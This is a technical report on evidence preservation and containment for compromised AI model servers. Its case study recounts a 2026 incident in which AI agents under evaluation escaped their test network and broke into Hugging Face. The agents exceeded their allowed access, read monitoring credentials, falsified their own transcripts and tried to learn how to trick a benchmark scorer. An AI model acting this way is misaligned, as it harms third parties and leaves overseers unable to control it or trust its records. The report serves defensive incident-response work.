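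The outbound rate is harder to predict. AWS lists 3.2 terabits per second of network bandwidth for the P6-B200, but most of that is for traffic among servers in a cluster. A larger model, the P6-B300, has 300 gigabits per second for ordinary traffic, according to AWS's *Accelerate large-scale AI applications with the new Amazon EC2 P6-B300 instances*.

AWS also limits a single connection outside a cluster to 5 gigabits per second, and a large instance's combined traffic through an internet gateway to half the available bandwidth (*EC2 instance network bandwidth*). Traffic to another AWS region or over Direct Connect, AWS's private line to a tenant's own premises, can use the full bandwidth, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 now supports more bandwidth and jumbo frames to select destinations* (2025).

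These are the shortest times in which 1 TB of weights could leave a server:

| Outbound path | Rate | Time for 1 TB |
|---|---|---|
| One internet connection | 5 Gbit/s | 27 minutes |
| Rate assumed in the timeline below | 10 Gbit/s | 13 minutes |
| P6-B300, many internet connections | 150 Gbit/s | 53 seconds |
| P6-B300, another AWS region | 300 Gbit/s | 27 seconds |

An intruder needs a destination that can receive data this quickly, so the highest rates are unlikely over the internet. They are more plausible if the intruder has rented a machine in another AWS region.

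A tenant can prepare for an incident by sending all outbound traffic through a proxy with a speed limit, which reduces how much data an attacker can take while responders collect evidence. At 1 gigabit per second, 1 TB takes more than two hours to leave, and at most about 278 GB can leave during a 37-minute delay in containment. The limit works only if the server has no other route out.

### A timeline for three policies

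Suppose software on a P6-B200 starts sending out 1 TB of weights at 10 gigabits per second, or 75 GB per minute, just as the response begins. Assume that terminating the machine takes it offline within one minute, isolating it takes two minutes, and preparing the memory capture takes three. The responders copy evidence at 1 GB per second, one kind at a time.

| Minute | Terminate at once | Isolate, then capture | Capture, then isolate |
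|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Responders terminate the instance | They request snapshots, protect the instance from deletion and start isolating it | They request snapshots and prepare the capture |
| 1 | The machine is offline; 75 GB has left | 75 GB has left | 75 GB has left |
| 2 | | Isolation takes effect; 150 GB has left | 150 GB has left |
| 3 | | They prepare the capture | Main memory capture starts |
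| 5 | | Main memory capture starts | 375 GB has left |
| 13 | | Capture continues | The last of the 1 TB leaves |
| 40 | | Capture continues | Main memory is complete; they start isolating the instance |
| 42 | | Main memory is complete; GPU capture starts | Isolation takes effect; GPU capture starts |
| 66 | | GPU capture is complete; they start copying local files | GPU capture is complete; they start copying local files |
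| 99 | | Collection is complete | Collection is complete |
| **Weights lost** | 75 GB | 150 GB | 1 TB |
| **Evidence kept** | Outside logs, and network-attached disks that AWS isn't set to delete | Disks, main memory, GPU memory and local files | Disks, main memory, GPU memory and local files |

Isolating the instance first keeps 850 GB of the weights from leaving, and the 150 GB that does leave isn't enough to run the model. Capturing memory first doesn't finish any sooner, because the team still has to spend two minutes on isolation afterward. It may produce a better record of the open connections, but the whole model would leave 27 minutes before the memory capture finished.

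Terminating the instance immediately reduces the data loss by 75 GB compared with isolating it first, but only because isolation takes two minutes in this example. A script that isolates the instance in ten seconds would limit the loss to about 13 GB and preserve the evidence.

In this example, the upload uses an open connection, so it may continue if responders change only the security group. They could then lose the full terabyte from a machine they believe is isolated, and the flow logs would arrive too late for them to stop the upload. They should change the network ACL at the same time.

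At the same rate, transferring a smaller model, such as a 70-billion-parameter model of 140 GB, takes under two minutes and finishes before isolation takes effect. Only an automatic response or a limit on outbound traffic would stop that transfer.

The delay also includes the time before anyone noticed. If the upload began ten minutes before the response, 750 GB has already left, and 900 GB will have left by the time isolation takes effect. If the flow logs show that the transfer finished the day before, there is much less reason to hurry, although the machine may still be sending new data or attacking neighboring machines.

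### When software reacts to isolation

Software on an isolated machine can detect failed connections or revoked credentials. An intruder could leave a script that deletes files and exits if it can't reach its controller for five minutes. The disk snapshots taken at the start of the response preserve the data on the network-attached disks, but nothing yet protects the data in main memory, GPU memory or local disks.

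An AI agent can also destroy evidence accidentally. When its commands fail, it may retry them, restart programs or delete temporary files to fix what looks like an ordinary fault. Each error message is added to its context, and some harnesses shorten older text to make room, so the original instructions may be gone before the harness's memory is captured.

If the agent's model runs on another machine, isolation stops its commands from reaching the instance, and only programs already running there can react. If the model and the harness are both on the isolated instance, the agent can keep working, so the team has more reason to capture memory quickly.

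Pausing the guest through the hypervisor can remove most of this problem, because the guest's software can't delete evidence or start another transfer while it is paused. Responders can then change the network rules, take disk snapshots and copy main memory through the hypervisor. If they can pause the guest in five seconds, the possible loss in the example falls to about 6 GB.

Pausing helps less if the team can't copy memory through the hypervisor. A capture tool inside the guest is paused too, so responders have to resume the guest to use it, which also resumes the suspect software. The software may then detect that the clock has jumped and the network is gone. Copying GPU memory has the same problem because the usual tools need the guest's driver. Even after the guest's processors stop, a GPU may finish work it had already started.

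Tenants of the large clouds generally can't pause an AI server themselves, but they can freeze a program inside it. Docker's "pause" command, for example, freezes every process in a container. A responder can freeze the suspect container, isolate the server and then capture main memory, including the frozen program. The operating system may still send data that the program had already handed to it. This method fails if the intruder controls the kernel, and a second program outside the container could detect the freeze.

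If responders can't pause or freeze the software, they have to weigh the chance that isolating it will destroy evidence against the chance that waiting will allow further harm. Suppose they estimate a 20% chance that the software will erase its memory when they isolate it, and a 5% chance that it will steal the weights during a 40-minute capture. Capturing first is better only if losing the weights would be less than four times as bad as losing the memory evidence (20% ÷ 5% = 4). These percentages are guesses, but writing them down can show what the team disagrees about. For a highly capable model, the theft of its weights would usually be much more than four times as bad.

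Even that comparison favors capturing first too much, because it assumes that the software won't notice the capture and react to that instead.

### What CISA required in 2020 and 2025

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has had to choose between evidence and containment for many organizations at once. Two of its emergency directives, which federal civilian agencies must follow, specify when to copy memory and when to disconnect.

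The first directive, CISA's *ED 21-01*, was issued on December 13, 2020, and concerned SolarWinds Orion, a network-monitoring program that attackers had altered to include a backdoor. It required all affected agencies to disconnect Orion or power it down immediately, but those with the necessary expertise first had to copy "system memory and/or host operating systems" from the affected servers and analyze stored network traffic. Agencies without the expertise had to skip these steps.

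CISA defined expertise as having trained staff and tools ready to copy memory immediately, so an agency that needed a week to find a tool couldn't use the evidence requirement as a reason to stay online. The "and/or" wording also allowed an agency to copy the host's operating system without its memory.

In supplemental guidance, CISA later explained what "disconnected" meant. Agencies that could collect forensic images, or were looking for a company to do it, had to take the machine off the network but leave it powered on. All other agencies had to power it off. This is close to the rule for a cloud quarantine, and it allows for a team that isn't ready to capture memory on the first day.

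According to CISA's *Remediating Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise*, every agency that had run an affected version had to analyze evidence from system memory, host storage, networks and the cloud. An agency that had powered down its server without first copying the memory could no longer analyze that memory.

The second directive, CISA's *ED 25-03*, concerned attacks on Cisco firewalls. Issued on September 25, 2025, it gave agencies until the end of the next day to submit core dumps from their public-facing ASA hardware, one of Cisco's firewall lines. A core dump is a copy of memory that a system saves when it crashes. If the result was "Compromise Detected," the agency had to disconnect the device immediately, leave it powered on, and report to CISA.

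The core dump came before disconnection because agencies used it to find out whether a device was compromised. CISA's *Supplemental Direction ED 25-03* also warned that any departure from its instructions might trigger measures that destroyed forensic data. The attackers had changed the command line so that pressing Tab to complete a command could crash the device. CISA told agencies to consult it before blocking addresses, because the attackers were watching for changes and could move quickly to new servers.

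CISA's instructions are the clearest official support for collecting evidence before containment, but they depended on what CISA knew about these attackers. It had seen their methods on other devices and gave agencies a tested sequence of steps and a deadline of about a day. A team facing unfamiliar software on a cloud server usually lacks that knowledge, and more model weights may be leaving the server every minute.

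Following CISA's instructions also meant losing some of the evidence in memory. Agencies had to save the results of several commands, power off the device and reboot it, then force a crash to produce the core dump. Powering off the device erased anything that existed only in memory. CISA accepted this loss because a fresh start gave the best chance of a successful core dump, and the attackers had altered some devices so that their access survived a reboot.

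CISA (2026) updated the directive on April 23, 2026, after finding Firestarter, malware that could survive software updates and reboots. According to Help Net Security's *New Cisco firewall malware can only be killed by pulling the plug*, Firestarter saved a copy of itself during an orderly shutdown, but an abrupt loss of power prevented this.

The updated directive still required agencies to collect evidence before cutting power. According to SecurityWeek, they had to upload core dumps and complete their checks by April 24, then hard-reset the devices by April 30. The Record's *CISA*, a news report from the same week, quotes the agency telling organizations not to unplug a device unless CISA directed them to.

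FedRAMP, the program that approves cloud services for federal use, gave cloud providers different instructions. FedRAMP (2026) made core dumps optional but required providers to unplug affected devices by April 29. It asked them to collect logs and check for signs of compromise before unplugging them.

### Extending the plan to 100 servers

Capturing each server before isolating it is unworkable with 100 P6-B200 servers, because the last one would stay online for about 61 hours if the team captured main memory one server at a time. Responders should isolate all the servers first, which a script can do in minutes, but keep the high-speed links within any group whose GPU memory they need.

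Even after isolation, the team probably can't copy everything. These are the totals, with the time needed to send them to one evidence store over a link of 100 gigabits per second:

| Evidence | Total for 100 servers | Transfer time |
|---|---|---|
| Main memory | 220 TB | 4.9 hours |
| GPU memory | 143 TB | 3.2 hours |
| Local disks | 3,072 TB | 2.8 days |

If each server wrote to its own network-attached disk, all 100 main memory captures could finish in the same 37 minutes. The tenant would need 100 large, fast disks, enough quota to create them and a capture tool that works on every server. The evidence would still have to move to the evidence account afterward.

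Some evidence is small enough to collect from every server. Responders can request snapshots of all the network-attached disks, export the provider's logs, and save each server's list of processes and connections. They can also checkpoint the agents' containers. If each checkpoint is 2 GB, all 100 take up only 200 GB.

The team has to limit full main memory captures to a sample of servers. The sample should include the server that raised the first alert, any server with unusual traffic, and at least one server for each kind of job. The 100-gigabit link could carry data from ten servers at once at 1 GB per second each, so the team could capture all ten in about 37 minutes.

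Random selection is a poor way to find a few compromised machines. If five of the 100 servers are compromised and the team picks ten at random, it has a 58% chance of missing all five. It would need to capture 45 to bring that chance below 5%. Capturing a few servers at random is still a useful check on the logs, since an intruder may have avoided suspicious traffic on some servers.

If each group of four servers holds one complete model, responders should copy the GPU memory of all four servers in one group rather than of one server from each of four groups. They can check the other groups' weight files by hash, and copy another group's GPU memory only if its files differ or someone may have changed its weights after loading. They should copy the agents' working files and logs from the local disks of every server.

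### When to terminate immediately

Immediate shutdown is right if isolation fails while serious harm continues, as when a server is still attacking others over high-speed links that the tenant can't close. Shutdown is also right if the software has control plane credentials that responders can't revoke quickly, because it could use them to undo the quarantine. After shutting down the instance, responders have to look for new instances that the software started with the same credentials.

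Shutting down also makes sense if the memory has little value, for example because the tenant has complete logs outside the machine and already knows which malware is on it, or if nobody can capture the memory within a reasonable time. In a less urgent case, responders should check for files on local disks before shutting the machine down.

Stopping the machine usually contains it as effectively as terminating it, and preserves the network-attached disks. Termination is better if someone might start the machine again. In either case, responders should first request snapshots and turn off delete-on-termination, which takes a few seconds, unless even that delay is dangerous. The team should agree on these conditions before an incident and give the responder on duty the authority to act on them.

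| Situation | What to do |
|---|---|
| Large server, no special circumstances | Request snapshots, isolate, then capture main memory, GPU memory and local files |
| Data is leaving or the software is spreading | Isolate immediately with a method that ends open connections, then request snapshots and capture memory |
| Small machine with a capture time under a minute and no sign of a transfer | Request snapshots, capture memory, then isolate |
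| The intruder is known to destroy evidence when contained, and a short delay is safe | Pause or freeze the software if possible; otherwise capture memory first, with a fixed time limit |
| The hypervisor can pause the guest and copy its memory | Pause, isolate, copy main memory and take snapshots before resuming anything |
| No capture tool is ready, but isolation works | Isolate, leave the machine running and find someone who can capture it |
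| Many servers are involved | Isolate all of them, collect small evidence from each and sample the memory |
| Isolation fails and serious harm continues | Terminate immediately |
| The software can undo the quarantine, and responders can't revoke its access in time | Terminate immediately and look for other instances it controls |
| Memory and local disks hold nothing the investigation needs | Request snapshots, then stop or terminate |

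## What was kept and what was lost in the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents must exploit software flaws. They weren't supposed to have internet access, but they could install software through Artifactory, a package server that OpenAI ran for them. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents used flaws in that server to get online, and between July 11 and 13 they took over parts of Hugging Face's production systems. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages through the server and about 700 of them joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work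 at METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

Both companies describe shutting down or rebuilding affected machines rather than quarantining them. Most of what the public knows therefore comes from logs, files that someone copied in time, and transcripts of the agents' reasoning, commands and results.

### The first alert and the rebuilt server

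On June 27, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to a port sweep, in which a program tries many network ports to find services it can connect to. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using Artifactory to leave each other messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that OpenAI didn't need to stop the run.

Agents had obtained administrator access to Artifactory the day before. They used it until July 4 to install plugins that ran commands on the server, so they had another week of access because of the advice. Even if the run had to continue, responders could probably have copied the server's disk on June 27 with little effort.

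Heavy traffic from the agents made Artifactory unavailable late on July 4. The next day, responders found the plugins, an unauthorized user account and other signs that someone had taken administrator control. OpenAI took the server offline, preserved the evidence on its disk and revoked the agents' credentials. However, the outage may already have erased the server's memory.

A rebuilt server was online at 01:16 UTC on July 6, about five and a half hours after OpenAI opened a security incident. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new research jobs, blocked the vulnerable paths and reported the flaw to JFrog, the developer of Artifactory. OpenAI restarted the cyber evaluations on July 7. Agents reached the internet again at 00:06 on July 8, about three hours after the earliest runs in Wijk and colleagues' data began.

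At 12:56 on July 6, three requests for outside addresses failed on the rebuilt server. So few failures are easy to miss, but they were a sign that something on the server was still trying to connect to the outside.

OpenAI had preserved evidence on July 5 but restarted the evaluations before it understood what the agents had been doing. On-call responders had noticed the message board on June 27, but OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't recognize its significance a week later. Reading the stored messages could have shown that agents were sharing ways to get online, which was a good reason not to restart after fixing only one flaw. It might not have revealed the flaw that agents exploited next, which nobody at OpenAI knew about.

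OpenAI told Wijk and colleagues that switching to the new server wiped the cache and erased all the messages on the old board. The messages may survive in the storage OpenAI preserved, but its report doesn't address this. The outside investigators saw one transcript from before the switch and no messages from June 26 to July 6. They had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that they weren't missing any critical steps from that period.

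### Stolen keys left in readable storage

The attack on Hugging Face ended on July 13, but OpenAI didn't yet know that its agents were responsible. On July 19, agents in another evaluation found what earlier agents had left in Artifactory's cache: a stolen signing key in encrypted form, the material needed to decrypt it, and code for forging administrator credentials. Anyone who could reach the server could read these files without logging in. The agents, which ran on a different model from the ones behind the Hugging Face attack, used the files to regain administrator access.

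Files that an intruder leaves behind are evidence, but the next intruder can use them. Responders should copy them to an evidence account, remove them from the live system and replace every key they contain. OpenAI couldn't have done this on July 13 because it hadn't detected the theft.

A monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC on July 19, and responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. OpenAI's table of events shows what happened in between:

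| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:43 | Agents used stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors |
| 15:59 | Agents gained full control of a machine that hosted Artifactory |
| After 16:35 | Agents opened a cloned copy of a machine's disk |
| 17:11 | Someone deleted containers and disks that the agents had created |

The cloned disk is another reason to move snapshots out of a compromised account, because an agent with enough control of the account can read the snapshots as well as delete them.

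The deletion at 17:11 came 26 minutes before responders began stopping the runs, and OpenAI's table doesn't show who did it. If agents did it, they erased those containers' memory before containment began. If responders did it, they chose to clean up before stopping the software that was causing the damage.

### What OpenAI copied and what it wiped

In the first hours of July 20, responders ended six pods that agents had created. (A pod is a group of one or more containers that Kubernetes manages as a unit.) OpenAI also reimaged the worker machines it knew the agents had compromised, which means replacing the contents of their system disks with a clean installation. Its report doesn't specify what, if anything, it copied from these machines first, so the effects below are what such actions normally do to evidence:

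| What OpenAI did | Usual effect on evidence |
|---|---|
| Copied files from an outside account that agents had used, then removed the public versions | Keeps the files |
| Disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used for messages | Leaves the contents in place |
| Removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created | Deletes the accounts' settings, but earlier log entries usually remain |
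| Ended six pods | Erases their memory and any files stored only inside the containers |
| Reimaged compromised machines | Erases main memory and most or all of the system disk |
| Started rebuilding the cluster, its database and its storage | Depends on whether anyone keeps the old disks |

The files from the outside account were useful almost immediately. The account belonged to a user of another company's storage platform, and agents had used it to hold stolen credentials and attack tools. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the files and contacted Hugging Face to have them replaced. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to its own break-in. Its investigators had also found the same account and the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server, so the two companies realized they were probably investigating the same attack.

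Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this discovery his favorite detail. It depended on OpenAI keeping the files, and if responders had deleted them without looking inside, the companies might have taken longer to make the connection. Hugging Face had announced the break-in four days earlier without knowing whose model was behind it.

OpenAI also copied the part of Artifactory's cache that held the agents' main message board. The copy contained about 20 million files and directories, from which Wijk and colleagues recovered more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI made the copy on July 20, the day after agents had regained administrator access, so an agent could have altered the messages before they were copied. Wijk and colleagues found attempts to edit or delete messages in the transcripts available to them, but none that succeeded. They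 consider significant tampering unlikely but can't rule it out, partly because they had no transcripts from July 19.

OpenAI also cut network access on July 20, first blocking all outbound traffic from the research containers and then removing Artifactory from that environment. If it had blocked that traffic before ending pods and wiping machines, it could have kept at least one compromised machine running in isolation for a memory capture. But the case against waiting was also strong, since agents had administrator control of the cluster and had read credentials for the monitoring tool. Responders who couldn't be sure of containing the agents had good reason to end the pods, but less reason to reimage every machine before copying its disk.

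### The checkpoint that turned up on July 29

An internal research model carried out most of the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public, carried out the rest. By July 23, OpenAI had reports that every job using the research model's family had been shut down and that its weights were locked down. On July 25, OpenAI stopped all training and inference (running a model to get its output) related to the research model and its derivatives. On July 29, it found and shut down one more checkpoint from the same family, which had been receiving little traffic.

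OpenAI moved the family's checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began replacing the encryption keys. This preserves the weights and makes them harder to steal. But a lockdown works only if the organization knows where every copy is, and OpenAI took six more days to find one of them.

Restricting access to the research model also kept it from the outside investigators. Wijk and colleagues couldn't send it any questions, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators could read what the model's agents had done but couldn't test whether it would do the same again or how its behavior changed with different instructions. Restricting access was reasonable so soon after the attack. A controlled test on an isolated machine could come later, as long as OpenAI keeps the weights and a record of the original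 settings.

### How Hugging Face reconstructed the attack

At first, Hugging Face had to work out what had happened without OpenAI's transcripts. By July 16, it had closed the flaws that let the attackers in, rebuilt the compromised nodes and replaced the affected credentials, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company had also hired outside forensic specialists and reported the break-in to law enforcement.

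The main source of evidence was a sandbox that neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face owned. It belonged to a customer of Modal, a cloud provider, and agents had taken it over and used it as a base on their way to Hugging Face. While shutting out the attackers, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from the sandbox. Those logs might have disappeared if the owner had deleted the sandbox first.

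Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), a technical timeline, followed on July 27. In its summary, which Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, reproduced, the company describes three steps:

1. It took the agents' actions from the sandbox logs and matched them to shell commands and to answers that agents had submitted to the benchmark.
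2. It compared those actions with its own logs, particularly those from its dataset-processing machines, its API and the affected pod.
3. It used AI models to decipher most of the material that the agents had encrypted.

The company recovered a record of about 17,600 actions taken between 02:28 UTC on July 9 and 14:14 on July 13, which it grouped into about 6,280 clusters. The true total may be higher. Agents also used other routes out of OpenAI's network, and the sandbox logs may not include some of that activity.

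Hugging Face first tried to analyze the logs with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked requests that contained real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, and ran it on its own machines, which also kept stolen credentials in the logs from reaching another company. Hugging Face estimates that the analysis took hours instead of days, and it advises other defenders to have such a model ready before an incident.

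The security company HiddenLayer obtained another set of evidence without access to OpenAI's or Hugging Face's internal systems. The agents had stored tools and stolen data in public Hugging Face repositories, and HiddenLayer's monitoring found two of these during the attack. It automatically listed 544 files and other objects and retrieved 510 of them, according to HiddenLayer's account in SC World's *Dead drops in public*. The uploads cover less than nine hours of the roughly 108-hour campaign.

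This collection is small, but it contains the agents' actual tools and output, which neither company could have altered. HiddenLayer points out that OpenAI and Hugging Face reconstructed their accounts from what logging systems kept. An organization under attack should therefore promptly ask outside security companies whether they have copies, especially if intruders used public websites that somebody may soon clean up.

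### What METR and Redwood couldn't establish

The outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI and reviewed about 1,300 transcripts. To check how complete the transcripts were, they picked 100 random messages from the message board and looked for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their data produced well over 95% of the board's activity from July 7 to 13. But most transcripts were missing some of their agent's activity, so the data covered only a little over 90% of it.

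Container resets explain part of the gap, and some transcripts end too early. Many agents, including all of the attack's main coordinators, also stopped at around 01:30 UTC on July 12, so nobody can be sure what they would have done next. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process ended them, but don't know what it was.

The transcripts also lacked timestamps for each action, which OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct with the time and computing power available. The investigators estimated the timestamps and checked their method against 20 that OpenAI had retrieved. Their estimates can show the order of events over hours, but they are weaker evidence of which agent acted first when the actions were only a few minutes apart.

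More seriously, agents falsified parts of some transcripts. Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they evaluated, and expect the real share to be somewhat higher. Every case they found was a small and obvious test. They looked for subtler falsification and found none, but successful falsification might be undetectable.

OpenAI reports that it observed attempts to manipulate records of agents' commands, but that none affected the logs its graders or monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with falsified entries in the transcripts OpenAI gave the investigators. The two might involve different runs or logs, but OpenAI doesn't explain the discrepancy. Until it does, a transcript entry that matters to a conclusion needs support from a record the agent couldn't reach, such as Hugging Face's platform logs.

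The investigators couldn't read 1,300 transcripts in six days because many were millions of tokens long, so they gave much of the work to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents made errors that the investigators sometimes didn't notice for a while. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues didn't catch it lying in its analysis, but they aren't confident they would have noticed if it had. A second analysis with a model from another developer would be a useful check.

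Despite these limits, the transcripts helped investigators determine why the agents attacked and how many were involved, which was much harder to do from the attacked machines' logs. Hugging Face could see the commands in those logs and inferred that the attack was an attempt to steal the benchmark's solutions. Wijk and colleagues could read the agents' reasoning, and concluded that the main motive was to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked so that the agents could trick it. Hugging Face's summary also refers to a single agent, while the investigators counted about 700.

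### How much access the investigators had

OpenAI chose the dates the outside investigation covered, supplied all the data and could remove any non-public information from the published findings. The investigation covered June 26 to July 13, which left out the misuse of Artifactory in May and the break-in to OpenAI's own systems on July 19. It also excluded OpenAI's response to the incident. The investigators could request data but couldn't search OpenAI's systems, so they relied on OpenAI's statement that the transcripts were unredacted.

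Their independence was also limited in a less formal way. METR accepted no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. Wijk and colleagues say they worried about discouraging AI developers from inviting outside investigators in future. They acknowledge that this affected some of their decisions in drafting and negotiating redactions, but they stand by their conclusions.

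OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit for the investigators, with about 285 transcripts that it had found by searching for signs of the attack. After the investigators questioned how it had chosen the data, OpenAI invited them back twice and eventually provided a much larger set, chosen by a simple search for use of the message board. The investigators state that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

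The larger dataset makes it less likely that OpenAI's selection distorted the account of July 7 to 13, but it does not reduce that risk for dates outside the agreed period. The public has only OpenAI's own account of the decisions on June 27 and the wiping of machines in July.

### Whether anyone captured memory

Neither OpenAI's technical report nor Hugging Face's disclosure of July 16 mentions a capture of main memory or GPU memory. Someone may still have made one. Both companies worked with outside specialists, including the security company CrowdStrike for OpenAI, and a public report can leave out much of what such specialists collect.

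If nobody captured memory, OpenAI probably lost less than most organizations would have, because its transcripts already contained most of the agents' working context. Memory could still have filled in recent activity missing from a transcript, or shown what was running on a machine whose transcript an agent had falsified. On the machines that agents took over on July 19, memory might also have contained attack code that the agents never saved to disk.

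Hugging Face had more to gain from preserving memory, because it started without the transcripts. A compromised node's memory might have held decryption keys or readable copies of the material that the company couldn't decipher. Rebuilding the node would have erased them.

OpenAI plans to respond faster to future incidents. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, and the company is working on a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody answers an alert. A rule like this could have changed the decision of June 27. But the plan doesn't include copying memory before an evaluation ends, so a faster shutdown could destroy evidence sooner. OpenAI could avoid this by having the automatic shutdown tool pause each agent's virtual machine and save its memory first.

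### Demands from state officials

Mack (2026) reported in *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records* that by August 3, fifteen state attorneys general had warned OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to preserve evidence of the incident. Their demand covered all records of the breach, including notes an agent had left for itself about escaping its controls, according to Stan (2026) in *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*.

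The warning came about two weeks after OpenAI began wiping compromised machines. It could protect the transcripts, the message board copy, the stored weights and the disk from July 5, but not the memory of a machine OpenAI had already reimaged. Responders need to decide what to keep before an official letter arrives, whatever their legal duties turn out to be.

Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, also subpoenaed OpenAI to examine whether its safety controls and oversight had violated the state's consumer protection laws (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*). On November 2, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reported that Delaware's Department of Justice had since served its own investigative subpoena. Investigators with subpoena power could ask for details missing from the public accounts,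 including whether OpenAI still has the messages from before July 6 and what it copied from each machine before reimaging it.

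## Keeping the evidence usable and deciding when to release the instance

Copies of a machine are useful as evidence only if someone can show where they came from and that nobody has changed them since. The chain of custody documents this by listing who held each piece of evidence, when, and what they did to it. It can't show what happened earlier, such as whether an agent altered the message board in the Hugging Face case before OpenAI copied it.

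### What to record

Responders should start the record when they decide to quarantine the machine, because isolating it and changing its role already alter it.

| Step | What to record |
|---|---|
| Decision | The alert, the instance's ID and account, and who authorized the response |
| Isolation | The old and new firewall rules and roles, and when each change took effect |
| Disk snapshot | The disk, snapshot and encryption key IDs, the times of request and completion, and whether the machine was running |
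| Memory capture | The tool's version and hash, the exact command, the start and end times, and any errors |
| Transfer | The sender, the recipient, and the file's size and hash at both ends |
| Analysis | Who opened which copy, and what they did with it |
| Deletion | Who approved it, and which copies remain |

Responders should write down their mistakes too. If a responder logs in and opens a few files without recording it, an analyst may later attribute that activity to the intruder.

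Software can keep much of this record. AWS's Automated Forensics Orchestrator stores the details of each capture in a database. After capturing memory, it can attach a security group that removes access for users, administrators and developers, partly to support the chain of custody. Kauffman and Jakubowski recommend running CloudTrail and AWS Config, which tracks changes to settings, in the evidence account. Neither service records why a person took a step, so the team still needs written notes.

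In *NIST Cloud Computing Forensic Reference Architecture*, Herman, Iorga and colleagues (2024) offer a method for finding gaps before an incident. (NIST is the US government's standards institute.) They paired 62 known difficulties in cloud investigations with 347 functions of a cloud system, such as internal audits and authorization. For each of the 21,514 pairs, they asked whether overcoming the difficulty would make the function easier to investigate. A team can ask the same question about its own systems. It might pair "collecting volatile data" with its model servers and discover that it has no working capture tool for them.

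One of their examples is an attacker who deletes logs. They suggest a validator that uses digitally signed digests, which CloudTrail offers as an option. Every hour, AWS signs a list of the hashes of the log files it has delivered, so a missing or edited file no longer matches the list.

The NIST pairings are based on a working group's judgment, not on tests, and they don't include instructions for capturing evidence. Herman and colleagues also warn that making a system easier to investigate may raise its costs or reduce privacy.

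### When to calculate a hash

A hash can reveal only changes made after it was calculated, so responders should calculate it as early as possible. A forensic workstation receiving the capture can hash the data as it arrives. This also saves time, because rereading a 2.2 TB memory capture at 1 GB per second takes 37 minutes. Responders should hash the file again in the evidence store and compare the results. They shouldn't rely on the checksum a storage service reports for a large upload, since it may combine the checksums of separate parts and differ from the hash of the whole file.

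An examiner can create a new disk from the disk snapshot and hash every block before mounting it. Another examiner can repeat this a year later and should get the same result.

Responders can't verify a live memory capture by repeating it. If they capture memory at 14:00 and again at 14:40, the two hashes will differ even if the tool worked correctly both times, because the instance kept running. They can use the first file's hash to check that the file hasn't changed since 14:00, but not that it matched the instance's memory. Confidence in the capture therefore depends on the procedure. The team should use a tool it has already tested on the same type of machine, save the tool's output, and have a second person watch if possible.

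Pausing the guest removes this problem, if the hypervisor supports it. Responders can copy the memory twice during the pause and compare the hashes before resuming the guest.

### Locking the copies

Write-once storage prevents a file from being changed or deleted until a set date. AWS calls its version S3 Object Lock, and Azure and Google Cloud have equivalents. In AWS's "governance" mode, people with a special permission can remove the lock. In "compliance" mode, nobody, including the account's top administrator, can delete the file or shorten the lock, but the team can extend it. It is therefore safer to start with a short lock, such as 90 days, and renew it, because a memory capture can be full of customers' messages and a ten-year lock on it would be hard to undo.

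A lock doesn't stop anyone from reading or stealing the file. It also fails if someone closes the account or deletes the encryption key.

Collectors should only be able to add files to the store, and analysts only to read them. Someone outside the response team should control deletion, the lock dates, the keys and the account. This also protects the responders, who may have made mistakes during the incident and could otherwise be accused of destroying the evidence. A small company could give this job to its lawyer.

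### What a court would need

AWS doesn't claim that evidence from its orchestrator is suitable for court, and Kauffman and Jakubowski say their framework isn't intended to produce evidence that is. A court might still accept such evidence, but the party presenting it would have to show that it is what they say it is, that the method was reliable and, in many courts, that they collected it lawfully.

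In US federal courts, Rule 902(14) of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets a qualified person certify in writing that a copy matches its original, usually by comparing hashes. This suits a disk snapshot better than a live memory capture, which has no unchanged original to compare with. For a memory capture, a witness would probably have to explain how the tool works and why its result is accurate, as Rule 901(b)(9) allows. The opposing side could cite the inconsistencies that Oliveri and Balzarotti found in all of their captures. The team should therefore support any important finding from memory with a disk or log record.

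### Who may order a capture

A tenant can generally copy its own instance, but it has duties to the people whose data is on the instance, including users whose requests are in memory. If the tenant licensed the model from another company, the license may restrict copying the weights. The tenant should decide in advance who can order a capture, including at night, and who may read the captured data.

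A provider acting without the tenant's consent has less freedom. Its contract usually bars it from accessing the tenant's content except in listed circumstances. Under the GDPR, the EU's main privacy law, a provider normally needs the tenant's documented instructions to handle personal data on the tenant's behalf.

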